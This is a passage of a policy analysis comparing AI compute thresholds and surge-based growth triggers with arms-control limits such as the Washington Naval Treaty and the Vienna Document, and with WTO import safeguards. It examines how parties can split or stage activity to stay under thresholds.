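The American ships involved a disputed interpretation of the treaty more than a plain falsehood. The treaty let a navy add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship for protection against air and submarine attack, and the United States applied this allowance to two battlecruisers it was converting into carriers. Excess weight does not prove intent to evade the limit either, since designers could only estimate a ship's weight before it was complete. Some estimates were too high. The American cruiser Pensacola came out about 900 tons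 under the limit, and the navy could have used that tonnage for armour.

The treaty had no inspections. It required each navy to report the displacement and main dimensions of new capital ships and carriers, but not those of cruisers, unless it was building them for a country outside the treaty. Observers on shore could not easily tell whether a cruiser exceeded the limit, because the treaty's definition of tonnage excluded fuel. A cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide sinks roughly one foot deeper for every 700 tons on board, so an extra 1,500 tons of armour would lower it by about two feet, as would 1,500 tons of fuel. A rival needed access to the ship itself. Britain got access to the Gorizia, a Zara-class cruiser, only because the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the last year of the treaty.

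### The Vienna Document's thresholds

According to the OSCE, European states began announcing their military exercises to each other in the 1970s because each Cold War alliance feared that the other would use a large exercise as cover for a surprise attack. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required early notice of exercises with 25,000 troops or more, and a 1986 agreement lowered this threshold to 13,000. Under the present rules, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012), governments give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and allow observation of those with at least 13,000. The number of major weapons in an exercise can also trigger these duties. The rules are politically binding but are not a treaty, and they carry no penalties.

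An exercise with 8,900 troops requires neither notice nor observers, and one with 12,900 requires notice but no observers. For a secretive army, observers are by far the greater burden.

A government must normally announce an exercise 42 days ahead. When the troops involved are not told in advance, it gives notice only when the exercise starts, because an earlier announcement would alert them. It also need not invite observers to such an exercise unless it lasts more than 72 hours.

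The document counts troops together when they take part in the same activity "under a single operational command". Whether simultaneous exercises count as one large exercise or many small ones depends on this phrase, and the government holding the exercises is the first to apply it.

### The dispute over Zapad 2017

Russia and Belarus held Zapad 2017 from 14 to 20 September. Belarus told the OSCE that it would involve 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold for observation. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* divides the official figure into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 troops in Russia. Russia gave no notice of its own, citing the small number of troops exercising on its territory.

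Western estimates were far higher but varied widely. General Ben Hodges, who commanded the US Army in Europe, said Russia had split the exercise to get around the reporting rules, according to Arab News' *NATO challenges Russia on military drill numbers* (2017). NATO made the same charge in a review article (2017). Igor Sutyagin of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London made the most detailed count in RUSI's *RDS Special*, using published information to list the units involved at each range.

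| Estimate | Troops | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 12,700 | The exercise as they declared it |
| RUSI, declared areas | About 23,000 | Areas officially reserved for Zapad |
| Hodges | More than 40,000 | The exercise with its separated parts |
| RUSI, total | About 48,000 | Exercises from Kaliningrad to Sakhalin |
| NATO | 60,000–70,000 | About 12,000 in Belarus, the rest in Russia |
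| Germany and Lithuania | Up to 100,000 | Not specified |

Russia rejected all of this. DW reported that before the exercise its ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, told journalists that Russia would allow observation only if the exercise met the threshold. Afterwards he said that NATO was counting every military activity in Russia as part of Zapad (Nordwall, *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*, 2017). Some Western specialists partly agreed with him. In Business Insider's *Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO*, Dmitry Gorenburg of the American research organisation CNA called the official count for Belarus and nearby parts of Russia "probably fairly accurate", but noted that Russia had held many other exercises nearby. Michael Kofman thought that most of those were not part of Zapad, though he found it hard to tell. Chatham House's *Five Things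 to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) judged that the true number was almost certainly lower than the figures in early Western reports.

The gap between RUSI's two figures helps distinguish division from false declaration. About 25,000 of its 48,000 troops exercised outside the declared areas, so whether they count depends on whether they belonged to the same exercise. Troops inside the declared areas are harder to exclude. For the three Russian ranges officially part of Zapad, the unit strengths in Sutyagin's list add up to about 7,100, nearly three times the 2,500 declared. Adding some 10,300 troops in Belarus brings the total to over 17,000. The true total would fall below 13,000 only if Sutyagin had overestimated the Russian units by a factor of about 2.6.

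That is possible, because he estimated the strength of many units without a headcount, and RUSI called the violation only "possible". An earlier RUSI commentary, *Zapad-2017*, put the total at 65,000 to 70,000, which shows how uncertain such counts are. Still, the list suggests that Russia divided the exercise and declared too few troops for the part it acknowledged.

NATO's record of earlier exercises supports the same conclusion. Between 2008 and 2017 Russia held six annual exercises in its western and southern military districts, where NATO says the document applies, and declared between 8,000 and 12,700 troops for each. Four of these figures were within 1,100 of the 13,000 threshold. For four exercises in the central and eastern districts, which NATO says lie outside the document's area, Russia declared 12,000, 20,000, 95,000 and 100,000. Economists detect bunching with a similar comparison,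 between places with and without a notch, although ten exercises are very few and NATO is a party to the dispute. A Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, also said at the time that the official figure for the 2008 exercise was an underestimate, meant to avoid inviting observers.

States could under-declare because the declared number determines whether observers must come, and only observers on the spot could properly check that number. The document also allows a small yearly quota of inspections, but a team of up to four people with 48 hours cannot count troops across several distant ranges.

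### Exercises without notice and later disputes

Russia often used the Vienna Document's exception for unannounced exercises after President Putin ordered higher military readiness in 2013. NATO cites a report by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's general staff, that Russia had held 24 such large exercises by November 2017. Some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops, more than eleven times the threshold for observation. According to NATO, Russia used one such exercise to mask troop movements at the start of the Ukraine crisis in 2014, which the document was meant to prevent.

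An army has good reason to test its readiness without warning, and by late 2020 Western forces were also holding more unannounced exercises, according to *Vienna Document* on Kris Yotam's wiki. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, proposed observation at equally short notice and a lower threshold for mandatory observation (NATO). *Security Index* (2022), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, suggested that Russia could make its unannounced exercises more transparent and open its major ones to full observation without any change to the Vienna Document.

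Russia and Belarus openly put the overall size of Zapad 2021 at about 200,000 troops. DW's *Russia and Belarus launch joint maneuvers* (2021) reported that only 12,800 of them would be in Belarus. Russia's defence ministry said that fewer than 6,400 on its own territory would be under a single operational command (The Moscow Times, 2021). Each figure is below the 13,000 threshold, but together they could total nearly 19,200. On the official figures alone, whether the threshold was crossed depended on whether two allies training together under one name had held one exercise or two. The 6,400 figure is hard to accept because Gerasimov put the troops at the Mulino training area alone at 20,000 on one day, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021*.

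In January 2022 Russia assured the OSCE that its next exercise with Belarus was below the threshold for notification. Before Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, other governments used the Vienna Document's procedure for questioning unusual troop movements, but Russia stayed away from every meeting, as Britain recalled in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026).

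Zapad 2025 reversed the pattern. Belarus first planned for about 13,000 troops near its borders with NATO countries, then halved the number and moved the exercise inland. It invited all the document's members, including Ukraine, although the smaller size meant it didn't have to (Chatham House, *Zapad 2025*, 2025). US Army representatives attended the part in Belarus. Putin announced that 100,000 troops were taking part in the whole exercise (AFP, *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills*, 2025). Lithuania's State Security Department estimates up to 30,000 and thinks he exaggerated to deter opponents. Because a government may understate its strength to escape a rule or overstate it to impress a rival, outsiders cannot correct declared figures by always adjusting them in the same direction.

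The 2011 text is still the current version of the document, and its members have not agreed on how to repair it. Russia opposed an update in 2020 because it wanted a broader arms-control agreement. In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, presented a plan to modernise such instruments by focusing less on troop numbers and more on behaviour that makes others fear an attack (Vindobona, *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control*, 2026). In September the head of Russia's delegation in Vienna blamed Western countries for ending a series of OSCE military agreements, according to Novosti's *ZAPAD SE ZAGLAVLJUJE U MILITARIZACIJI*.

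### What the agreements still achieved

The overweight cruisers look minor beside what the Washington treaty removed. According to *Washington Naval Treaty*, the Americans gave up 30 capital ships that they had or were planning, the British 23 and the Japanese 17. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a slide presentation and therefore a weak source, puts the total at more than 1.6 million tons. Twenty cruisers that were each 1,500 tons too heavy would have added 30,000 tons, less than one battleship of the maximum size.

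Even without the treaty, the navies would not have built and kept all of those ships. Some were old and others existed only as plans. Japan could not have matched American and British industry in a long race, and all five governments had reasons to save money after the First World War. But Japan had already begun work on four battleships and four battlecruisers, all much larger than the ships they were to replace. For 14 years, the treaty probably prevented much of that programme and of its American and British counterparts, though new cruisers offset some of the reduction. The treaty allowed any member to end it after 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

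The Vienna Document achieved less of its purpose than the naval treaties did. A navy that exceeds a 10,000-ton cap by 15 per cent still builds a much smaller ship than it might have, whereas an army that declares 12,700 troops escapes observation however many it sends. The EU's compute threshold has the same weakness because it triggers scrutiny rather than capping size. The Vienna Document did give other states declared figures to challenge. After the 2017 exercise, NATO members confronted Russia with the difference between its earlier briefing and what they had seen, and Stoltenberg considered this a reason to continue the briefings. Such exchanges may have helped other governments judge how far to trust Russia's assurances in 2022, but they did not prevent the invasion.

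### Where the comparison with compute is weak

Ships and troops are much easier to watch than software. A cruiser took two or three years to build in a known shipyard and then stayed in service for decades, so a rival who doubted its tonnage in 1930 could still measure it in 1936. A training run may last weeks inside an ordinary-looking building. The developer then uses the chips for other work, and the finished model's parameters do not show how much data it was trained on, which is one of the two variables in the usual formula for training compute. A developer can also copy a model to another country in minutes.

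Splitting an activity to stay under a threshold also sacrifices less in AI. An army that really splits an exercise loses practice in commanding a large force, which is often the reason for holding it, but a developer can train one model in successive stages and lose little. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no rule for adding training runs together. Such a rule would count the stages as one activity, as the "single operational command" criterion was supposed to do for troops.

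Limits on compute have one advantage over limits on tonnage, which is that a data centre can record its operations as they happen, while nobody could weigh a cruiser at sea. But a foreign government would need confidence that the records were complete, and the Zapad disputes suggest that a state's own figures provide little assurance when others cannot check them.

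## Triggers that fire only on sharp increases

The Washington Naval Treaty and the Vienna Document set fixed numbers, which did not depend on what a party had done the year before. A surge trigger compares present activity with past activity and fires only on a steep rise. If x(t) is the metric in period t, B(t) is the baseline and g is the growth that the parties allow, the trigger fires when

x(t) > (1 + g) × B(t).

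The agreement between A and B sets g at 1, so a run must exceed twice the baseline to start the freeze. A rise in x(t) within the allowance has no consequence. Neither does a fall of any size, which makes the trigger asymmetric.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose A's largest runs in three successive years were 100, 200 and 60 units. If g is still 1, the largest run A can train in the fourth year without triggering a freeze depends on the baseline.

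| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Largest run without a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year | 60 | 120 |
| Average of the last three years | 120 | 240 |
| Highest ever | 200 | 400 |
| Year 1, fixed | 100 | 200 |

The previous-year baseline gives the lowest limit because A has just had a quiet year, which means this baseline penalises restraint. A highest-ever baseline removes that penalty, but a single exceptionally large run then raises the limit permanently. Because an average lags behind growth, it is stricter than it looks on a party that grows steadily. If A has trained runs of 100 units for years and then grows as fast as a three-year average permits, it reaches about 805 units after five years, compared with 3,200 under a previous-year baseline.

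If the baseline stays fixed at its year-1 value, the surge trigger becomes an ordinary threshold at 200 units. Drafters can avoid this by letting the allowance compound, so that the limit after n years is (1 + g)^n times the original baseline. But a party can then make a sharp increase without triggering the rule, as long as it stays within the rising limit. For example, a party that stays at 100 units for two years can go to 800 in the third.

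Amodei's proposed waiting period does not name the baseline that a model's capabilities must significantly exceed. Small improvements would escape the wait if each model is compared with the company's preceding one, but would add up and eventually trigger a wait if the comparison is with the last model that had to wait. Anthropic's voluntary version, as Häggström quotes it, covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so in effect any increase over the highest capabilities yet reached triggers the wait. That wait is only 14 days, though Amodei has said that it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

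### Steady doubling, a sudden jump and the length of the window

Suppose for now that A trains one large run a year. If A starts at 100 units and each run is just under twice the size of the last, the runs reach almost 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 units. A never triggers the freeze, though after five years its runs are about 32 times their original size. A fixed cap of 1,000 units would have stopped it in the fourth year. Going from 100 to 1,000 units in one step triggers the freeze at once, but getting there in four annual increases of 78 per cent (178, 316, 562 and 1,000) does not trigger it at all.

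A's total growth also depends on how often it may use its allowance. If the doubling limit applied each quarter, A could grow almost sixteenfold in a year. To keep the annual limit at 2x, the quarterly limit would have to be about 19 per cent, since 1.19 to the fourth power is about 2. A trigger set that low would fire on most new generations of models, because developers train their largest models at intervals and the size rises in steps.

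The agreement between A and B is looser than a quarterly limit. Its baseline is the largest run of the previous 12 months, including last week's run. A could train runs of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 units as fast as it could finish them, and none would exceed twice the baseline, because the 12-month window only determines how long an old run counts. To limit growth to 2x a year, the agreement would have to compare each run with the largest one that A had finished at least 12 months earlier.

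Very short windows also work poorly with long training runs. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. A nine-month run spans at least three quarters. If a quarterly rule assigns all of a run's compute to the quarter when it ends, a quarter with no finished run sets a baseline of zero for the next. If the rule spreads the compute over the run, inspectors need reliable monthly records instead of one total. An annual comparison avoids most of these problems but reacts later.

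### Is it safe to leave slow growth alone?

The main argument for a surge trigger is that a sudden jump leaves the least time to react. Amodei wants capabilities to advance slowly enough that risk prevention "has time to keep up". Suppose warning signs appear at a tenth of the compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If the largest runs double every year, people have 3.3 years between the first signs and the danger. They have about 20 months if the runs grow fourfold a year, and no time if a developer jumps tenfold. This reasoning holds only if warning signs appear at the lower level and somebody acts on them.

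Slow growth can also leave too little time. Suppose capability doubles each year while safeguards, measured on the same scale, improve by 50 per cent. The doubling trigger never fires, yet after five years capability has outgrown the safeguards by a factor of 4.2. Amodei's concern is the difference between the two rates, and a surge trigger with a fixed g measures only one of them.

Others think the danger depends on the level a model reaches, however slowly it gets there. In Häggström's analogy, the driver in the fog goes over the cliff at any speed. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a milder version from OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control. A company post he wrote with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adds that this could happen even with a perfectly aligned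 system. On this view, a slow approach helps only by giving people time to learn. OpenAI's proposed limits would accordingly rise as confidence in safety measures grows, not as time passes.

OpenAI's experience with mathematics gives some support to the view that levels matter. Its researchers had given models open problems for over a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another after they upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. A trigger that watched for sharp falls in perplexity would have caught this only if the upgrade had also moved the score sharply. Such a trigger detects jumps in its metric, which need not coincide with jumps in danger. It would probably not have fired between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's models improved greatly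 while their scores hardly changed. It might well have fired afterwards, since thezvi sees a huge leap in the score from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

The AI Futures Project objects to slowing AI research by a constant proportion, because most of the extra time would come while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when haste is riskier and stronger models could help with safety research. Its members all favour aggressive pacing from roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI, but they disagree about whether to begin now. A surge trigger with a constant g has the same weakness as a constant proportional slowdown, because it treats a doubling from 100 units to 200 the same as a doubling from 1,600 to 3,200. If the group is right, g should shrink as models become more capable.

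A surge trigger is also supposed to spare ordinary growth, which it does only if g is larger than that growth. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler estimate, the agreement between A and B would freeze both parties in its first year. Allowing up to fivefold growth a year would spare a developer on the trend, but would permit an increase of about 3,100-fold in five years. A drafter can easily find a value of g well above normal growth and well below alarming growth in a slow-moving industry, but there may be no such value in AI, where many people want to reduce the normal rate itself.

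### Who would sign, and whom inspectors would examine

Parties with opposed forecasts may both accept a surge trigger, as they may other conditional restrictions. Suppose that a party loses 10 if it is frozen and gains 12 if its rival is frozen, because the freeze prevents the rival's surge. Party A thinks surges are unlikely and gives each party a 5 per cent chance of triggering a freeze on itself, so it expects to lose 0.5 and gain 0.6. Party B puts both chances at 80 per cent, so it expects to lose 8 and gain 9.6. Both should sign, since each expects a net gain.

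The result changes if B expects to make the breakthrough itself. If B puts its own chance of a surge at 80 per cent and A's at 20, it expects to lose 8 and gain only 2.4, so it refuses. Disagreement about how fast the field will move makes a surge trigger easier to agree on, but a party's confidence in its own lead makes it harder. The leading developers, whose signatures matter most, have the most reason for such confidence. Even after signing, A may prefer to withdraw when a freeze comes, because it would lose the full 10 and had accepted the freeze thinking it would almost certainly never face one.

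Finally, if g is high, the trigger will rarely fire for large developers, so inspectors will have few of those cases to examine. Small developers grow faster, though, so without a minimum size, inspectors could spend most of their time on companies that raise little concern.

Comparing each developer with its own past avoids the difficulty of comparing perplexity between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so they would appear closer to any common limit than they are. But if a company changes how it divides text, the change could look like a jump or hide one.

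### A limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

The best-known growth limit for AI is a global ceiling that rises each year. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed that training runs should grow by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the largest permitted run would grow by a factor of about 1.58 each year, doubling every 18 months and increasing a hundredfold in ten years. At the time, the largest runs were growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Nardo modeled the target on the climate movement's 2°C target and deliberately attached no policy, so that people who disagreed about policy could still agree on the target.

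The baseline is 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2022, which makes the limit in year t equal to 10^(24 + 0.2 × (t − 2022)). Nardo chose a date in the past so that nobody could obtain a looser limit by delaying negotiations. This choice also makes the limit very strict:

| Year | Largest permitted run under the target |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
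| 2042 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| 2050 | 4.0 × 10^29 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the target, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029. Two models had passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, seven years before the target would have allowed it. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, but the target would not permit them until mid-2048. The proposal would therefore act at first as a moratorium on frontier training runs, and would limit their growth only after the target had caught up.

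One reader of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* objected that companies without their own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though some states kept their weapons. The reader answered that those states could back their monopoly with threats of force, while OpenAI could not. This is a serious objection to setting the baseline in the past. Restarting the limit at 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would partly answer it, but would allow training runs of 10^28 FLOP in 2036, about 16 times the original limit for that year.

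Like a fixed threshold, a growth limit on raw compute becomes looser as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a developer on Nardo's path would increase its effective compute about 4.75-fold a year (1.58 × 3). Over five years, its raw compute would grow tenfold and its effective compute about 2,400-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, which would raise the annual increase in effective compute to about 5.5-fold.

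These products assume that algorithms would improve as fast under the limit as they did before it. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that require compute, so slower growth in experimental compute eventually slows algorithmic progress in proportion. Suppose, in round numbers, that efficiency triples each year while experimental compute quadruples. Slowing compute growth from fourfold to 1.58-fold a year cuts it to a third of its former rate, measured in orders of magnitude. Efficiency would then improve only about 1.44-fold a year, and effective compute would grow about 2.3-fold instead of 4.75-fold.

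Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this model on two AI families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. As the model predicts, the length of the tasks that the AI could complete rose with training compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. They do not consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up research without more compute, but many supporters of a slowdown worry that it can. Nardo's target limits the size of a training run, not the total compute for experiments, so a developer that may not train a larger model could use its spare chips for more experiments, and its algorithms might then improve faster than before. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 4.75.

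The target leaves the metric open, but Nardo suggests accounting for efficiency with an "effective training footprint", which multiplies a model's compute by the saving from any major algorithmic innovation. If that saving is threefold a year, the largest permitted run must shrink in raw compute by about 47 per cent a year, because 1.58 divided by 3 is 0.53. By 2026 it would be about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the size at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. Depending on the metric, the same 0.2 target can therefore allow rapid growth in effective compute or require a steep cut in raw compute.

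Someone would also have to estimate the saving. Readers of the proposal suggested estimating it from an average score on many benchmarks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The reader who first suggested benchmarks soon noticed that developers could respond by moving into fields the benchmarks did not cover.

### Smoothing a jump or dividing it

When A spreads a tenfold rise over four years, it complies fully, and B sees models of 178, 316 and 562 units before the one of 1,000. The agreement has worked if B wanted time to prepare, but it has failed if B wanted to keep A below 1,000 units. A is likely to smooth its growth when delay does it little harm, when no rival outside the agreement can reach 1,000 units first, and when it expects the agreement to last.

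A can also divide a jump into smaller steps, so that the records look smooth but B gains no time. Under the flawed 12-month window, A can train models with 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 units within a few months. The three preliminary runs use 875 units, which brings the total to 1,875, less than twice the compute of a direct jump. The total stays below twice the target for a target of any size, because each preliminary run is half the size of the next. If the rule counts every run separately, A can avoid the extra compute by training one model in five successive stages of 200 units. No stage exceeds twice the baseline, and the finished model has had 1,000 units of training.

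A developer can also divide training among several companies if the rule gives each company its own baseline. Five affiliates that have each trained 100 units may each train 200, and their owner can then combine the five models into one system. Nardo's footprint would catch both methods, because it includes the compute of any earlier model that a new one builds on and adds up the compute of a combined system's components. The published definition has no rule for distillation, though Nardo says the list of rules is incomplete.

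A company is likely to divide a sharp increase into smaller parts when the law counts the parts separately and they are easy to reassemble but hard for inspectors to connect. Inspectors should find it fairly easy to connect the stages of one model in a single monitored data centre. Connecting the work of affiliates in several countries is much harder, for much the same reason that observers could not agree on where Zapad 2017 ended. To tell division from honest smoothing, an inspector can ask how long each intermediate model existed before the next one, and whether anyone outside the company could examine it in that time.

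### The all-or-nothing jump

When a party expects to trigger the freeze in the agreement between A and B whatever it does, or decides that the freeze is worth accepting, it has an incentive to jump as far as it can. The freeze always lasts 12 months and forbids only runs larger than the one that triggered it, so a bigger jump lets the party do larger runs during the freeze.

The table compares three plans. A trains one run a year, and the freeze covers the whole year after a jump. A repeats its large run during the freeze so that it still counts toward the baseline afterwards.

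| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every year | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Jump to 250, then double | 250 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Jump to 1,000, then double | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The small jump puts A 50 units ahead in the first year but behind in every later year, while the large jump keeps it ahead throughout. A jump to 400 units matches steady doubling from the second year on. A party that can afford the compute should therefore stay at or below 200 units or go well beyond 400. A notch also leaves a gap just above the threshold, but this trigger has a worse result because it rewards very large jumps. A French firm that passes 50 employees has no reason to hire thousands, because its duties do not become lighter as it grows.

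An all-or-nothing jump also requires enough chips, and a growth limit can leave plenty of them idle or in other uses. The AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder" and fears a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolves. Another reader of Nardo's proposal said the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Otherwise the surplus would make it easy for someone to rush ahead. Nardo's limit does rise faster, doubling every 18 months, but total compute grows with spending on chips as well as with their quality. If the total compute available for AI kept growing 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning assume, it would increase about 1,160-fold in five years while the permitted run grew tenfold. A party that broke the limit could then make a far larger jump than it could have made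 at the start.

Such a jump is most likely when the response does not grow with the size of the crossing, the party already has the chips, and being first is very valuable. It is also more likely when a party thinks the agreement will soon collapse or its rival is about to jump. It is less likely when the response takes away what the jump gained. The freeze leaves that gain in place, because A keeps its 1,000-unit model and may use it freely. Amodei's waiting period removes part of the gain, because the company may not use the new model to improve later ones until the wait ends.

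Even that rule slightly favours large steps when each wait has a fixed length. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, putting three successive improvements in separate models means 42 days of waiting in total, while putting them all in one model means 14. Anthropic would have to hold back the first two improvements to save those 28 days, which may not be worth it. With 90-day waits, combining the improvements would save 180 days and be much more tempting.

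## Import-surge safeguards in trade agreements

Since the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, a government that has promised low tariffs has been able to suspend the promise temporarily when imports of a product rise sharply. Trade lawyers call this a safeguard. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has administered the GATT since 1995, has two models. Under the general model, the importing government must investigate and show that the imports are injuring its producers. Under the model for farm products, it may charge an extra duty as soon as imports pass a threshold set by a formula.

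In the agreement between A and B, the party that surges must freeze. A trade safeguard gives the other side a much larger role, because the importing government counts the imports, decides whether to act and collects the duty.

### Safeguards that require proof of injury

Article XIX of the GATT and the Agreement on Safeguards govern general safeguards. A government may apply a safeguard if a product arrives in such increased quantities, "absolute or relative to domestic production", that it causes or threatens serious injury to the domestic industry. Falling imports can therefore count as an increase if domestic production falls faster. For example, if imports fall from 100 tonnes to 95 while domestic production falls from 400 to 300, imports rise from 25 to 32 per cent of production. Investigators must also examine sales, productivity, profits and employment, and must not attribute harm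 from other causes to imports.

Neither text specifies how large the increase must be. The best-known guidance comes from *Argentina – Footwear*, a 1999 decision of the WTO's Appellate Body. Argentina had compared shoe imports at the beginning and end of a five-year period. Imports had been declining since 1994, and the size of the increase depended on which years Argentina chose. The Appellate Body ruled that an increase must be "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough", in both quantity and quality, to cause or threaten serious injury. It added that investigators should examine the recent past, not a five-year trend.

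On this reading, the general safeguard is a surge trigger with no numerical threshold. It would probably not help an industry that loses its market through 15 years of small increases in imports. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so exporters can't stop just below it, and the importing government may find out only after years of litigation. In March 2002 the United States restricted steel imports through ten measures. Eight WTO members complained, a panel ruled against every measure they challenged, and the Appellate Body largely agreed, according to *United States Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*. The United States withdrew the measures in December 2003, so its steel producers had about 20 months of protection they were not entitled to. The undefined phrase "significantly greater capabilities" in Amodei's waiting period could lead to similar disputes.

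The footwear ruling also requires governments to show that the developments behind an import increase were unexpected when they made their tariff promise. This condition comes from Article XIX, which refers to imports that increase "as a result of unforeseen developments". The Agreement on Safeguards omits the phrase, and the panel had concluded that the negotiators dropped it on purpose, but the Appellate Body disagreed. *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (Miranda and Sánchez-Miranda, 2019) lists this among the Appellate Body's problematic findings. In an AI agreement, such a condition would prevent a rise in compute from triggering the safeguard if the parties had forecast that rise when they signed.

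Governments use general safeguards despite these hurdles. In April 2026, a WTO committee reviewed actions on 38 products that members had reported since the previous October, 12 of them steel or other metal products (World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* (2026)).

### The volume trigger for farm products

Article 5 of the WTO's *Agreement on Agriculture* lets some governments impose an extra duty on imports without proving injury. This was part of a bargain in the Uruguay Round, the trade talks of 1986 to 1994. Governments that converted import quotas and similar barriers into tariffs could reserve the right to impose the extra duty on the affected products. Thirty-three WTO members have this right, counting the European Union as one.

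The trigger compares this year's imports with the average of the previous three years. The increase allowed before the trigger is set off depends on the share of the country's consumption that imports already supply. The first three columns below follow *Tariff Implementation Issues* (2021), a paper the United States submitted to the WTO. The last column gives the steady growth rate that never sets off the trigger if total consumption is constant and the import share stays within its band.

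| Import share of consumption | Basic trigger, as a percentage of average imports | Adjustment for the latest yearly change in consumption | Steady growth that stays below the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 125% | Subtract a fall | About 12% a year |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 110% | Add a rise or subtract a fall | About 4.9% |
| Over 30% | 105% | Add a rise | About 2.4% |
| No consumption data | 125% | None | About 12% |

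Suppose a country has averaged 1,000 tonnes of imports and 5,000 tonnes of consumption a year. Its import share is 20 per cent, so the basic trigger is 1,100 tonnes. If consumption has just risen by 80 tonnes, the trigger is 1,180. If it has fallen by 80, the formula gives 1,020, but the trigger may not go below 105 per cent of average imports, so it is 1,050.

The growth rates in the last column follow from the lag in a three-year average. If imports grow at a rate g each year, the ratio of this year's imports to the average is

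3 / [1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)² + 1/(1 + g)³].

If imports grow by 12 per cent a year, each year's imports are 124.9 per cent of the average for the previous three years, just under the 125 per cent trigger. Imports can therefore triple in ten years without setting it off.

But that growth would usually move the product into a stricter band. If consumption is constant and imports start at 5 per cent of it and grow by 12 per cent a year, the three-year average of imports passes 10 per cent of consumption in the ninth year. The limit then falls to 110 per cent, and the same growth that had stayed within the limit for eight years sets off the trigger. Unlike the agreement between A and B, the formula combines a rate with a level.

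Once imports pass the trigger, the government may raise the ordinary duty by up to a third, for example from 60 to 80 per cent, until the end of the year. The increase does not apply to imports within a tariff quota, an amount that a country admits at a lower duty.

The trigger can be met in a year when imports fall, because it compares them with the average of the previous three years. If imports in four successive years are 100, 100, 160 and 155 tonnes, they fall in the last year but still exceed the threshold of 150 tonnes, which is 125 per cent of the three-year average of 120. In the American paper's count of 375 volume actions between 2009 and 2018, about a fifth occurred in years when imports had fallen.

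In 155 of the 375 actions, imports were below 125 per cent of the average, and the trigger was met only because the importing government had supplied consumption data that lowered it. Those data are sometimes inconsistent. Costa Rica reported consuming about 474 tonnes of brown rice in 2015 and 490 in 2016, but a year later it reported 500 tonnes for both years. The discrepancy is small and may come from rounding, but the later figures show no change between the two years, and the formula uses year-to-year changes in consumption.

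### The price trigger and its 1986–88 baseline

A government can instead use a trigger based on low prices, but it cannot use both triggers on the same product at the same time. The price trigger applies to each shipment separately. Its reference price is the average import price in 1986–88, including insurance and freight, in the importing country's currency. The extra duty depends on how far the shipment's price is below the reference price.

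| Part of the shortfall below the reference price | Share of that part payable as extra duty |
|---|---|
| First 10% | None |
| 10–40% | 30% |
| 40–60% | 50% |
| 60–75% | 70% |
| Above 75% | 90% |

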